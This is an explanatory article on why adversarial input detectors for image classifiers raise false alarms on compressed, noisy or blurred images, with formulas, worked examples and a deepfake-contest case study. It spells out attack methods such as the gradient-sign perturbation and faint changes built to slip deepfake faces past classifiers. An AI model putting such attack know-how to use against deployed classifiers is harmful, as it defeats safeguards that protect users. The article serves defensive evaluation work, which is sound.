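# False alarms of adversarial input detectors on ordinary noisy data

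## What is an adversarial input detector, and when is an alarm a false one?

An adversarial input is an input that someone has altered to make an AI model give a wrong or unsafe output. In images, the alteration is often too faint for a person to see. An adversarial input detector is a program that checks the model's inputs and raises an alarm when one looks like an attack. It can miss an attack, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging an input that isn't one. False alarms are hard to avoid because the pixels of harmless images have usually been changed too. Phones compress images, websites resize them, and people crop them and take screenshots of them.

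The best-known adversarial image comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern to a photograph and so changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave it. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the example: the classifier's answer goes from "panda" to "gibbon", while a person sees the same panda. The pattern is not random. For every pixel value, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error, and then moves it a small fixed step that way:

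x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, J the model's error and ε the size of the step.

The number ε is the attacker's budget, which most work on images defines as the largest change allowed to any one pixel value. An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255 (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019), and a common budget is 8/255. A value of 120 can then become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of at most about 3% of the full range. Changes this small can be enough to defeat a classifier. In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), Yun, Masukawa and colleagues tested one that labelled 92.49% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to zero under an attack that repeats the step above many times within the 8/255 budget.

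### Score, threshold, alarm

A detector usually reduces each input to one number, the score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019) describe a simple version in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*. It runs an image and its mirror image through the classifier and measures how much the two sets of class probabilities differ. Mirroring a picture of a dog doesn't change what it shows, so the two sets should agree. If they differ by more than the threshold, the detector rejects the image. Other detectors compute their scores from other signals, such as the model's internal activations, but compare them with a threshold in much the same way.

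Unlike a detector, a purifier alters every input to try to remove any attack before the model processes it, without deciding whether a particular image is adversarial. A detector's mistake on a harmless image raises an alarm that somebody may notice, but a purifier's mistake damages the image and may worsen the model's answer without raising an alarm.

Suppose someone tests a detector on 1,000 harmless images and 100 adversarial ones, at three settings of the threshold (the figures are invented):

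| Threshold | Harmless images flagged (of 1,000) | Adversarial images flagged (of 100) | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 60 | 1% | 60% |
| Middle | 50 | 85 | 5% | 85% |
| Low | 200 | 95 | 20% | 95% |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless images that set off the alarm, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial images that do. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) reports both as a "detection rate", which is the FPR when the images are clean and the TPR when an attacker has altered them. The share of alarms that are real attacks also depends on how common attacks are.

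Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless images. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis, with one point for each possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, equals the share of all pairs of one attack and one harmless input in which the attack scores higher, with ties counted as half. *VisualMontage* (2026) uses this share as its definition of AUROC. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table above allows 100,000 such pairs, and joining its points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.947, so the adversarial image would score higher in roughly 94,700 of them.

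*GraphRectify* (2026) describes AUROC as a measure of ranking quality regardless of the threshold, which makes it a weak guide to false alarms, because their rate depends on the threshold. The same detector, with the same AUROC of 0.947, flags one harmless image in a hundred at the high setting and one in five at the low one. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) chooses the threshold in a common way, using clean development images and a target FPR of 2%, and then tests on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images. The FPR on clean images in such an experiment mostly reflects the chosen target. Whether it holds for other kinds of harmless images is an open question.

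### Three harmless cases

"Harmless" covers at least three situations, which a single FPR can easily mix together:

1. A clean image, much like the ones the developers used for training and calibration.
2. A distorted image that the model still classifies correctly.
3. A distorted image that the model gets wrong.

An alarm on a clean or distorted image that the model classifies correctly is false by any definition, because there was no attack or error to detect.

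How many distorted images fall on each side of the line depends on the severity of the distortion. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and recorded how often a classifier still named the object. It was right on 93.7% of the originals, 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four. With mild brightening, then, most alarms would land on images the model handles perfectly well. At the far end most would land on images it gets wrong. (At that end it is also fair to ask, as they do, whether a washed-out picture of a dog still deserves the label "dog".)

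### Is the alarm false if the model was wrong anyway?

A detector may flag an overly bright image of a ship that the model classifies as a plane, even though nobody has attacked the image. Researchers disagree about how to score that alarm, as well as alarms on clean images that the model gets wrong.

One view is that an alarm is false whenever no attacker has altered the input. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) formalises this by counting the rejection of any unperturbed example as an error. Without some such penalty, a defence that rejected every input would look perfectly secure. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) applies the same principle to distorted images. It includes artificially corrupted images in its evaluation to check that the detector responds to attacks and not to noise in general, and it reports an AUROC of 0.99 with Gaussian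 noise.

*Feature-Filter* (2021) also holds that a good detector should pass naturally noisy images as benign. But its test includes only noise that leaves the model's prediction unchanged, and Yun and colleagues apply the same filter in their random-noise test. This removes most of the disputed images before the FPR is calculated. A low FPR on such a test suggests that the detector rarely flags noisy images when the prediction stays the same, but it is little evidence of how often the detector flags them when the prediction changes.

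Others define a false alarm by whether the model's answer was right. Bahat and colleagues designed their mirror-image test to catch both "natural errors" and "adversarial errors", so they count an alarm on an unattacked image as a success if the model got that image wrong. The test relies on the fact that correct classifications tend to hold when an image is mirrored, while incorrect ones tend to shift. Its single score detects adversarial errors noticeably better than natural ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it reached an AUROC of 0.966 against attackers who did not know about the detector, but 0.823 for natural errors, which a separately trained network raised to 0.884. (Both comparisons count an answer as right if the true class is among the model's five best guesses.) An operator who uses the detector as a general error alarm can expect it to miss a fair number of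 ordinary mistakes.

Guérin and colleagues go further and argue that the only sensible way to judge such a monitor is by whether it catches errors, partly because the alternatives are vague. They ask whether changing a few random pixels counts as an adversarial attack if it produces some extra misclassifications. The formal definition does not settle this. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a 2021 survey by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, defines an adversarial input as one that lies within a small distance of the original and receives a different label. Sensor noise can happen to meet both conditions, and the pixels do not show whether a change was deliberate.

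They also simulated a perfect detector of unusual inputs, one that flags everything unlike the training data and nothing else, and scored it on 27 combinations of datasets with two networks. Even with images of new classes, where the model cannot be right, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the model's errors, because some errors occur on ordinary images. With distortions such as blur and brightness, it also rejected many images that the model had classified correctly. So even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would raise false alarms, including by the more forgiving count. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same measure for the same reason, to avoid having to define what counts as unusual.

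The choice can change the published FPR a little or a lot. Yun and colleagues give enough detail to work out a mild case. Their classifier is right on 92.49% of clean images. With the detector set to a 5% FPR, 88.70% of clean images are both correctly classified and unflagged. The flagged 5% therefore consists of about 3.8 points of images the classifier gets right and about 1.2 points of images it gets wrong. The FPR is 5% when counted by attack and about 4.1% (3.8 out of 92.5) when counted by error.

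The gap between the two counts widens as the model gets worse. The ImageNet classifier that Bahat and colleagues used gets 81% of photographs right on its first guess. A detector that did exactly what they want, flagging every error and nothing else, would have an FPR of zero by their count and 19% if every alarm on an ordinary photograph counted as false.

Distortion has the same effect. If a detector flagged 5% of the images a model gets right and half of those it gets wrong, its FPR on the brightness figures above would depend on the counting method. Counting by attack, which covers all unattacked images, the FPR would rise from about 8% on the originals to 33% at the highest brightness. Counting by error, which covers only the images the model gets right, it would stay at 5%.

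*AdvCheck* (2023) collected harmless images that a classifier got wrong, some straight from the training data and some with simulated weather. It reports a detection rate of up to 97% on them, against roughly 70% for rival methods, and presents this as an achievement. If only attacks count as correct detections, the same figure is an FPR of up to 97%, and the rival methods did better.

Counting by error also has a drawback, because it makes the detector's score depend on the quality of the classifier. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a method can score better by lowering the classifier's accuracy, because this can add easy-to-spot failures to its own test set. They still want researchers to judge such methods by the classifier's actual failures, but with a measure that takes accuracy into account. For tests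 on new classes, they suggest leaving out images from familiar classes that the classifier gets wrong, so that these don't affect a method's score.

*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) uses another convention. It counts a clean image as a false positive if the detector flags it, or if the detector doesn't flag it but the model mislabels it. By that rule, 260 of 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images were false positives, as were 2,206 of 5,000 (44%) from Tiny ImageNet, a cut-down version of ImageNet. The 44% is an upper limit on the false alarm rate, since it includes an unstated number of images that raised no alarm.

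The two sides of the main dispute are answering different questions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) allows for both, noting that some settings can tolerate a refusal to classify very noisy inputs while others need a correct answer. The best guide to whether an alarm is false seems to be what happens after it. If the system asks for another photograph or passes the case to a person, an alarm on an image the model would have got wrong is useful, whatever caused the error. If the system blocks an upload or treats the sender as an attacker, an alarm on an innocent sender's image is false, even if the model would have got the image wrong. The ordinary definition of FPR, the share of harmless inputs flagged, treats any alarm without an attack as false.

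### Clean test sets and messy uploads

Most published false positive rates (FPRs) were measured on clean images. Aldahdooh and colleagues compared eight detectors on four standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and Tiny ImageNet. The images in each collection are all the same small size, such as 32 by 32 pixels in CIFAR-10. Jaeger and colleagues found a similar pattern in research on detecting model failures. Researchers mostly test on images from the same source as the training data or on entirely new classes, and seldom on familiar objects under unfamiliar conditions.

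The images people upload differ from those in test collections. *Feature-Filter* notes that many real images contain natural noise, although reliable data on what people send to deployed systems is hard to find. The way the test is usually built also matters more than the size of the images. Researchers typically make the adversarial images by attacking clean ones from the same collection, so the attack is the only disturbance in the test. A detector that flagged every disturbance would therefore get a perfect score.

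## Why can compression or noise look like an attack?

Detectors measure side effects that attacks tend to have, such as an answer that changes easily or an unusual pattern inside the model, but harmless processing can cause them too. JPEG compression, for example, alters most of the pixels in a photograph by amounts that people seldom notice.

### How JPEG changes an image

A JPEG encoder first separates the image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and usually shrinks the colour channels. It then treats each channel in the same way:

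1. It cuts the channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
2. It rewrites the 64 pixel values of each block as 64 frequency coefficients. The first gives the block's average. Low-frequency coefficients describe gradual changes across the block, and high-frequency ones describe fine detail that alternates from pixel to pixel.
3. It divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are mostly larger for high frequencies, where people are less likely to notice an error.
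4. It stores the whole numbers compactly, with no further loss. To show the image, a decoder multiplies them by the step sizes and converts the coefficients back into pixels.

Most of the damage comes from rounding. With the usual brightness settings at quality 75 (out of 100), the step is 8 for the block's average and 50 for the finest diagonal detail. A block-average coefficient of 37 is divided by 8 to give 4.6, which rounds to 5 and is restored as 40. A fine-detail coefficient of 20 is divided by 50 to give 0.4, which rounds to 0, so that detail disappears. The encoder also rounds each block separately, so neighbouring blocks may no longer meet smoothly, leaving a faint edge between them that adds fine detail the original didn't contain.

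*Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise*, a 2026 NDSS security conference paper by Shen, Bi and colleagues, notes that adversarial changes commonly appear as high-frequency components. JPEG compression also tends to alter these components, and by a similar amount, a few brightness levels per pixel. The main difference is direction, because an attacker chooses each change to increase the model's error, while JPEG rounds without reference to any model.

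A change that isn't aimed at fooling a classifier can still cause many errors. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested an ImageNet classifier on photographs with heavy random noise. It classified 57% correctly when the noisy images went straight into the model, but only 10% on a public set of similarly noisy photographs stored as JPEG files. In one example, its answer changed from "space shuttle", with 99% confidence, to "submarine". This shows that a barely visible change from compression can be enough to change the label, though the images were already very noisy, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence about ordinary photographs.

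JPEG compression can also partly undo a small attack. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, attacked ImageNet photographs with the one-step method described earlier and then compressed them at quality 75. The classifier gave its first-choice label an average probability of about 0.6 on the originals. An attack of one brightness level per pixel cut this to below 0.15, and compression raised it to just over 0.4. Compression barely helped against attacks of five or ten levels.

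Collections such as ImageNet consist of JPEG files, so Dziugaite and colleagues think an attack probably moves an image out of the set of possible JPEG images and recompression moves it back. JPEG's rounding steps roughly fit this explanation. At quality 75, half the rounding step for brightness coefficients is between 2.5 and 30, depending on the frequency. A one-level attack shifts a typical coefficient by about 1, which rounding will often remove, while a ten-level attack shifts it by about 10. But the photographs had been rescaled and cropped before the attack, so the old JPEG blocks no longer lined up with the new ones, and compression couldn't just restore the old values. Dziugaite and colleagues say they do not yet know why recompression works.

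According to the study, random noise, like an adversarial perturbation, almost certainly takes an image out of the JPEG set. Being outside that set is therefore poor evidence of an attack. Compression also shifted the classifier's probabilities on unattacked photographs. The shift was downward on average and smallest where the classifier was most confident. Many detectors raise an alarm on that kind of shift.

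### Comparing answers before and after a change

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, run the classifier on an image and on several simplified copies of it. One copy has fewer colour levels. Another has gone through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and a third through a filter that averages similar patches. The score is the largest change in the classifier's output:

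score(x) = maxᵢ ‖g(x) − g(sᵢ(x))‖₁

Here g(x) is the list of class probabilities, sᵢ is one of the simplifications, and ‖·‖₁ means adding up the absolute differences. The score ranges from 0, when the outputs are identical, to 2, when each output assigns all its probability to a different class. The method assumes that simplifying an image removes any attack but preserves the content, so the prediction for a clean image should stay the same.

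Suppose a classifier knows three classes (cat, dog and fox) and the detector uses two simplifications. All the probabilities below are invented:

| Image of a cat | Original output | Fewer colours | Median filter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.91, 0.06, 0.03 | 0.86, 0.09, 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Adversarial | 0.04, 0.93, 0.03 | 0.30, 0.65, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.56 |
| Blurred | 0.78, 0.17, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.24, 0.06 | 0.19, 0.74, 0.07 | 1.18 |

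For the blurred cat, the median filter gives |0.78 − 0.19| + |0.17 − 0.74| + |0.05 − 0.07| = 1.18. Xu and colleagues set their threshold for CIFAR-10 at 1.14, which would flag this image along with the adversarial one. The classifier labeled the blurred cat correctly, but the image was close enough to the decision boundary that a little more smoothing changed the label.

Blur can raise or lower the detector's score. A median filter changes an already smooth image less than a sharp one, which lowers the score, but the classifier also has less detail to spare, which raises it. The assumption that filtering barely changes the classifier's output on ordinary images fails under any distortion that leaves the correct class only slightly ahead of the others.

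Simplifying an image can change a model's prediction even when the image is an undistorted photograph. The median filter alone lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.84% to 89.29% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.70% to 65.40% on ImageNet. For each dataset, Xu and colleagues set a threshold for the change in output that at most 5% of legitimate images exceed. The thresholds were 0.0029 for handwritten digits, 1.14 for CIFAR-10 and 1.21 for ImageNet. Simplifying a clean digit hardly changes the output, so a slight smudge or a coarse scan could be enough to exceed the threshold. The thresholds for photographs are much higher because simplifying some clean photographs changes the output far more.

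When a detector takes the maximum score across several simplifications, adding another can catch a new type of attack but can never lower a harmless image's score. At a fixed threshold, false alarms can therefore only stay level or increase. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the maximum also selects whichever simplification does the most damage to a legitimate image.

### Distance from familiar images

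Another family looks at the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an image's activations lie from those of the nearest class in the training data:

M(x) = max꜀ −(f(x) − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ꜀)

Here f(x) is the activations at one layer, μ꜀ is the average activations of class c, and Σ is the covariance, which describes how activations normally vary around those averages. M(x) is a confidence score, so low values trigger the alarm. The quantity after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to shifts in directions where activations normally vary little.

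A shift of 2 in an activation adds 2²/4 = 1 to the squared distance if the activation's variance is 4, but 2²/0.25 = 16 if its variance is 0.25. If the training photographs were all sharp, an activation that responds to sharpness will have varied little, so a modest blur can look like a big departure.

The formula assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of the same shape. The final score is a weighted sum over layers, with weights that the developers fit on validation examples. Lee and colleagues found that early layers often separate unusual images better than the last layer does. Early layers respond mostly to edges and textures, which compression, blur and sensor noise alter. A detector that relies on these layers may therefore become more sensitive to both attacks and harmless processing.

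They also meant the score to detect inputs other than attacks, and tested it on both adversarial images and pictures of house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. An alarm on a badly distorted photograph is therefore arguably correct.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measure the neighbourhood of an image instead of its distance from a class. Their detector finds the k nearest clean training images in a random batch, measured by activations, and estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance:

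LID(x) = −( (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / rₖ) )⁻¹

where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th neighbour and rₖ the distance to the furthest of the k. With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is about 1.7. With neighbours at 3, 3.4, 3.8 and 4, it is about 8. The furthest neighbour is equally far away in both cases, but in the second there is nobody close by and then a crowd. That is typical of a point in a space with many dimensions.

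The reasoning is that natural images occupy a low-dimensional surface in the space of possible pixel values. An attack can change every pixel independently, which pushes the image off that surface, where the estimate should be higher. Random noise also changes every pixel independently, so by this reasoning alone it should trigger the detector too.

In experiments by Ma and colleagues, noise did not look like an attack, at least at the network's last layer. They gave noisy images the same overall amount of change as adversarial ones and plotted the scores of 100 images of each kind from CIFAR-10. The scores of noisy and clean images were nearly the same, while the adversarial scores were much higher. Apparently the random change had little effect by the time it reached the network's output, but the directed change still had a large one. This is good evidence that noise and attacks can be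 told apart when both are very small, but weaker evidence about everyday noise, because the attack looks for the smallest change that works and the matching noise was just as faint. The experiments also left out images that the classifier got wrong before any change.

The detector uses a classifier to combine the estimates from all layers, and it also helped that the classifier's training data included noisy images labelled as harmless. Ma and colleagues reasoned that models should cope with random noise and that noisy inputs should not count as attacks. The training data did not include compressed or blurred images.

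### Consistency between layers

Yun and colleagues' detector combines two tests to look for a mismatch between the early and late layers of the same network. They assume that an attack starts as a tiny change and then grows suddenly at one or a few layers, while a harmless change passes through more evenly.

The first, the recovery test, uses small auxiliary networks that learn on harmless data to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of a late one. The squared error at layer k is eₖ, and the score over m layers is

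RT(x) = [log m − H(softmax(e))] × log(average of eₖ)

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the errors are spread. If every layer has the same error, the first factor is zero. If one layer has almost all of it, the factor approaches log m. A high score therefore means that the errors are large and concentrated in a few layers.

To check the assumption, Yun and colleagues compared clean images with altered copies across 12 combinations of datasets and models. At least one layer amplified the change beyond its normal range in 87.51% of attacked copies, but in only 3.57% of harmless ones. However, the harmless copies were random crops, mirror images and images with random noise. Developers routinely train classifiers on crops and mirror images, so blur and JPEG compression may behave differently.

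Their mathematical argument gives some reason to expect false alarms. They prove that the reconstruction error at a layer rises if a disturbance changes that layer by more than a certain margin beyond what the auxiliary network can reproduce. The disturbance doesn't have to come from an attacker, so a blur that removes early texture signals but leaves the late layers mostly unchanged could meet the same condition.

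The second test, on the output layer, applies a few learned image transformations and asks whether the prediction moves a lot compared with the activations. For one transformation, the score is

LT(x) = log(H(p) · Δℓ + ε) − log(Δz + ε)

where p is the list of class probabilities for the original image, Δz is the change in activations and ε is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Δℓ is the squared distance between the transformed image's probabilities and complete certainty in the original answer. This means that the score depends on confidence as well as stability. Suppose a transformation leaves the output exactly as it was. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the product H(p) · Δℓ is about 0.00007. With 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is about 0.23, more than 3,000 times as large, although neither prediction moved. Any distortion that makes the model less sure of itself,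 as fog or blur often does, will tend to raise this score.

The detector combines the tests by ranking each score among harmless images, converting the rank to a position on a standard bell curve, and adding the squares of the two positions. Squaring removes the sign, so an unusually low score counts as much as an unusually high one. If the two scores were independent, a 5% false positive rate would put the threshold near 6, and a position of −3 on either test would exceed it, because (−3)² = 9. An image that is unusually easy to reconstruct, such as a heavily smoothed portrait, might therefore raise an alarm. Yun and colleagues warn that a threshold set on the original data can flag too many harmless images after a severe shift.

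### Classifiers trained on attack examples

The detectors so far start from a theory of what attacks do. A developer can also skip the theory, collect clean and adversarial images, and train a second classifier to separate them. In its simplest form it computes

P(attack | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · φ(x) + b)))

where φ(x) is a list of measurements of the image or of the model's response to it, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe versions that work on the raw pixels, on the model's output, and on gradients. Some add "adversarial" as an extra class to the original classifier.

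A classifier trained to tell attacks from harmless images works in use only if the differences it learned in training still separate the two. If every harmless training example is clean, the classifier can succeed in training by flagging any disturbance, just as a detector can in the usual tests.

One detector in the survey uses natural-scene statistics, which describe how pixel values vary once the local average and contrast have been removed. In undisturbed photographs these values follow a fairly regular distribution, and the detector learns how attacks distort it. Engineers also use these statistics to estimate how much blur, noise or compression has degraded an image, so the detector is likely to react to those changes as well as to attacks.

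File formats could provide another shortcut. If the clean training images come from JPEG files and the adversarial ones have not been compressed since the attack, the classifier can learn to recognise JPEG traces instead of attacks. It might then flag a harmless screenshot saved in another format and miss an attack saved as a JPEG. Adding compressed, resized and noisy images to the clean training set removes some of these shortcuts, but only for the distortions the developer included.

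### Response to added noise

Some detectors add noise on purpose and watch what happens. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, measure

Δ(x) = ‖h(x) − h(x + η)‖₁

where h(x) is the list of class probabilities and η is random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A large Δ raises the alarm. The assumption is that a natural image sits securely within its class, while an adversarial one has only just crossed a decision boundary, the border at which the model's answer changes. A small random push can then send it back.

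It takes less added noise to make the model misclassify a harmless image that is already noisy. The variances of independent noise sources add, so camera grain with a standard deviation of 0.10 and test noise of the same strength combine to √(0.10² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.14. If the model can name the object at noise levels up to 0.12, a clean photograph passes the test, but the grainy one may well fail it.

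Attackers who know about this test can push an image further past the boundary, so that random noise no longer changes its label. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second test, which counts how many steps an attack on the submitted image needs to change its label. A high count is suspicious because natural images usually lie close to some boundary in a direction that an attacker can find. A harmless image must now keep its label under random noise and lose it within a few steps of a deliberate attack, so either test can raise a false alarm.

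Falcon, a detector by Shen and colleagues, tries to choose the noise better. They define an image's tolerance as the strongest added noise that leaves its label unchanged. In one example, an ordinary photograph of a football kept its label up to a noise level of about 2.4, while the adversarial version changed label at 0.1. Any level in between exposes the attack without changing the original's label. Stronger noise would change the clean photograph's label too, causing a false positive, while weaker noise would leave the adversarial label in place and miss the attack.

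The right range differs between images, and some images have none. When Shen and colleagues added ordinary random noise to 3,000 images from three collections and to their attacked versions, the clean image did not always tolerate more noise than the attacked one. They attribute this to noise landing on the parts of the picture the model relies on. In their tests, a rival method that adds random noise and checks whether the label changes flagged 24% of clean celebrity faces as attacks.

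Falcon instead compresses and reconstructs each image with a network that has seen only clean examples, and uses what the reconstruction misses, the residual n, as its noise pattern. It adds σ·n to the image and computes

score = Flag + (1 − Cos)

Flag is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't, and Cos is the cosine similarity between the outputs before and after. Shen and colleagues propose a threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, a changed label is enough to trigger an alarm, no matter how low the model's confidence in the original label was.

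A second network sets σ by trying to minimise 1/σ + 0.1·‖σn‖. The first term favours strong noise, to expose attacks, and the second favours weak noise, to spare clean images. The minimum lies at σ = √(10/‖n‖), which makes the total amount of added noise √(10·‖n‖). If the network reached this minimum exactly, an image with four times the residual would receive twice as much noise. Harmless grain and JPEG block edges are hard to reconstruct, so they would enlarge the residual, and the image would receive more added noise even though it could tolerate less.

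### Do noise errors and adversarial errors share a cause?

These noise tests rely on the assumption that models can withstand random noise but not attacks. Ford and colleagues argue that the errors caused by noise and by attacks are much more closely related than this assumption implies.

Their argument treats an image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, which makes 3,072 dimensions for CIFAR-10. Suppose the decision boundary near the image is flat and everything beyond it is an error. If random noise of standard deviation σ causes an error with probability μ, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

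d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so d is about 0.23. The noise itself moves the image much further, typically by σ√3072 ≈ 5.5. Nearly all of that movement is wasted, because it spreads over thousands of directions and only one leads straight to the boundary. An attacker can put the whole change into that direction and needs less than a twentieth of the distance. On this view, adversarial examples are what one should expect from any model that makes even occasional mistakes in noise.

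Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula predicts the distance to the nearest error well for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. The match varies between images. The formula predicted 0.246 for one image where an attack found an error at 0.189, and 0.081 for another where the attack found one at 0.159. The researchers also cite a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If noise causes errors at rate μ < ½, at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error.

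Robustness to adversarial attacks is less closely linked to robustness to distortions other than noise and blur. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial images made it more robust to noise and blur, but reduced its accuracy in fog and under the most severe contrast change, where it fell from about 85% to 55%. One model trained on handwritten digits became more robust to small attacks but not to noise.

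Even if noise and attacks cause classifier errors for the same reason, a detector may still be able to tell them apart, depending on what it measures. In the flat-boundary example, the 1% of noisy copies that the model gets wrong lie on average only about 0.03 past the boundary, and a minimal attack also stops just past it. Squeezing and noise tests respond largely to closeness to the boundary, so they would have trouble telling these copies from the attack. The other 99% of noisy copies are on average about as far from the boundary as the clean image, so these tests are less likely to flag them.

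Size is a better clue, at least for heavy noise, which in this example moves the image 24 times as far as the attack. The detector never sees the original, so it has to estimate the disturbance from the image itself, but noise that heavy should leave visible grain. Compression errors are closer in size to attacks. On the same scale, a JPEG error of two brightness levels per pixel moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.43, compared with 0.23 for a minimal attack and about 1.7 for an attack that uses its full budget of 8/255 on every pixel.

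## What happened when detectors met JPEG images of unknown quality?

In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) tested three ways of detecting adversarial images of faces. All three did well in some early trials on small, tidy sets of images, but much of that success disappeared with JPEG compression or a larger test set.

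The work grew out of a contest on deepfakes, images that AI has generated or altered to show a real person. ImageCLEF, an evaluation campaign for image analysis, ran the contest in two rounds in 2026. Teams first made fake faces meant to get past deepfake classifiers, which judge whether a face is real or fake. They then had to sort 24,404 images into real and fake, and the organisers gave them no training data. These images included real ones and fakes from the organisers, the internet and the first round.

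For the first round, Kim and colleagues generated 1,002 faces and added a faint adversarial change to each, at most 2/255 per pixel, so that deepfake classifiers would take them for real. They designed the change to survive JPEG compression, and about 90% of the faces got past the organisers' classifiers. Since they also had the clean version of every face, they could ask, on their own initiative, whether deepfake classifiers can help to detect attacked images. A clean deepfake counts as a harmless input here because nobody has altered it to mislead a model.

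### Eight classifiers and three crops

While preparing the attack, the team noticed that cropping an image to the face often weakened it, but by very different amounts. Some deepfake classifiers recovered sharply and others stayed fooled. Their first detector uses this difference:

1. It makes three cropped copies of the image: the centre, a random region and the face.
2. It runs the original and the copies through eight deepfake classifiers.
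3. It records how far each crop moves each classifier's output, which gives 8 × 3 = 24 numbers.
4. A random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, turns the 24 numbers into a probability of attack. An alarm follows if this passes 0.5.

None of the 24 numbers was much use alone, as the best had an AUROC of 0.761. Combined, they had an AUROC of 0.981 on about 1,000 test images, with false alarms on fewer than 0.5% of clean fakes. The accuracy was 93.2%, so if half the test images were attacks, the detector missed roughly 13% of the attacks.

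The harmless images in this pilot were AI-generated faces that the team had made and not yet attacked. The false positive rate of under 0.5% therefore doesn't show how often the detector would flag real photographs or compressed files.

To find out what else would set off the detector, Kim and colleagues distorted twenty real images and compared the resulting 24 shifts with those of suspected attacks. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers follow the same pattern and 0 when the patterns are unrelated. (Their text mentions nine distortions, but their results cover ten.)

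| Distortion of a real image | Similarity to suspected attacks |
|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 70 | 0.964 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 0.952 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.921 |
| Gaussian noise, weak (σ = 0.02) | 0.890 |
| Rotation by 20° | 0.826 |
| Rotation by 15° | 0.817 |
| Gaussian blur, weak | 0.765 |
| Gaussian noise, stronger (σ = 0.05) | 0.682 |
| Gaussian blur, stronger | 0.674 |
| Poisson noise (as from low light) | 0.642 |

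JPEG compression resembled an attack most closely at all three settings, which fits with the fact that, like attacks, it makes small changes to fine detail. Weak noise was almost as similar. For both noise and blur, the weaker version looked more like an attack than the stronger one.

Kim and colleagues go too far in concluding that the patterns for JPEG and attacks are indistinguishable. Cosine similarity ignores size, so compression could move the same classifiers in the same pattern but by less. The two were also largely separable in an earlier test of theirs, where a random forest reached an AUROC of 0.952 on 400 attacked images and 400 real ones compressed at qualities from 50 to 80. They took this as a hint that training on compressed images could make the method robust, but they don't report trying this on the full test set.

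The original detector did badly on that test set. The organisers did not say how the images had been processed, so the team estimated each image's JPEG quality from its block artefacts, the faint edges between JPEG's 8-by-8-pixel blocks. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Estimated JPEG quality | Images | False-positive rate | False alarms (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 556 | 87.2% | 485 |
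| 50 to 59 | 618 | 71.7% | 443 |
| 60 to 69 | 469 | 43.1% | 202 |
| 70 to 79 | 823 | 23.0% | 189 |
| 80 to 89 | 1,091 | 10.5% | 115 |
| 90 or more | 2,445 | 6.7% | 164 |

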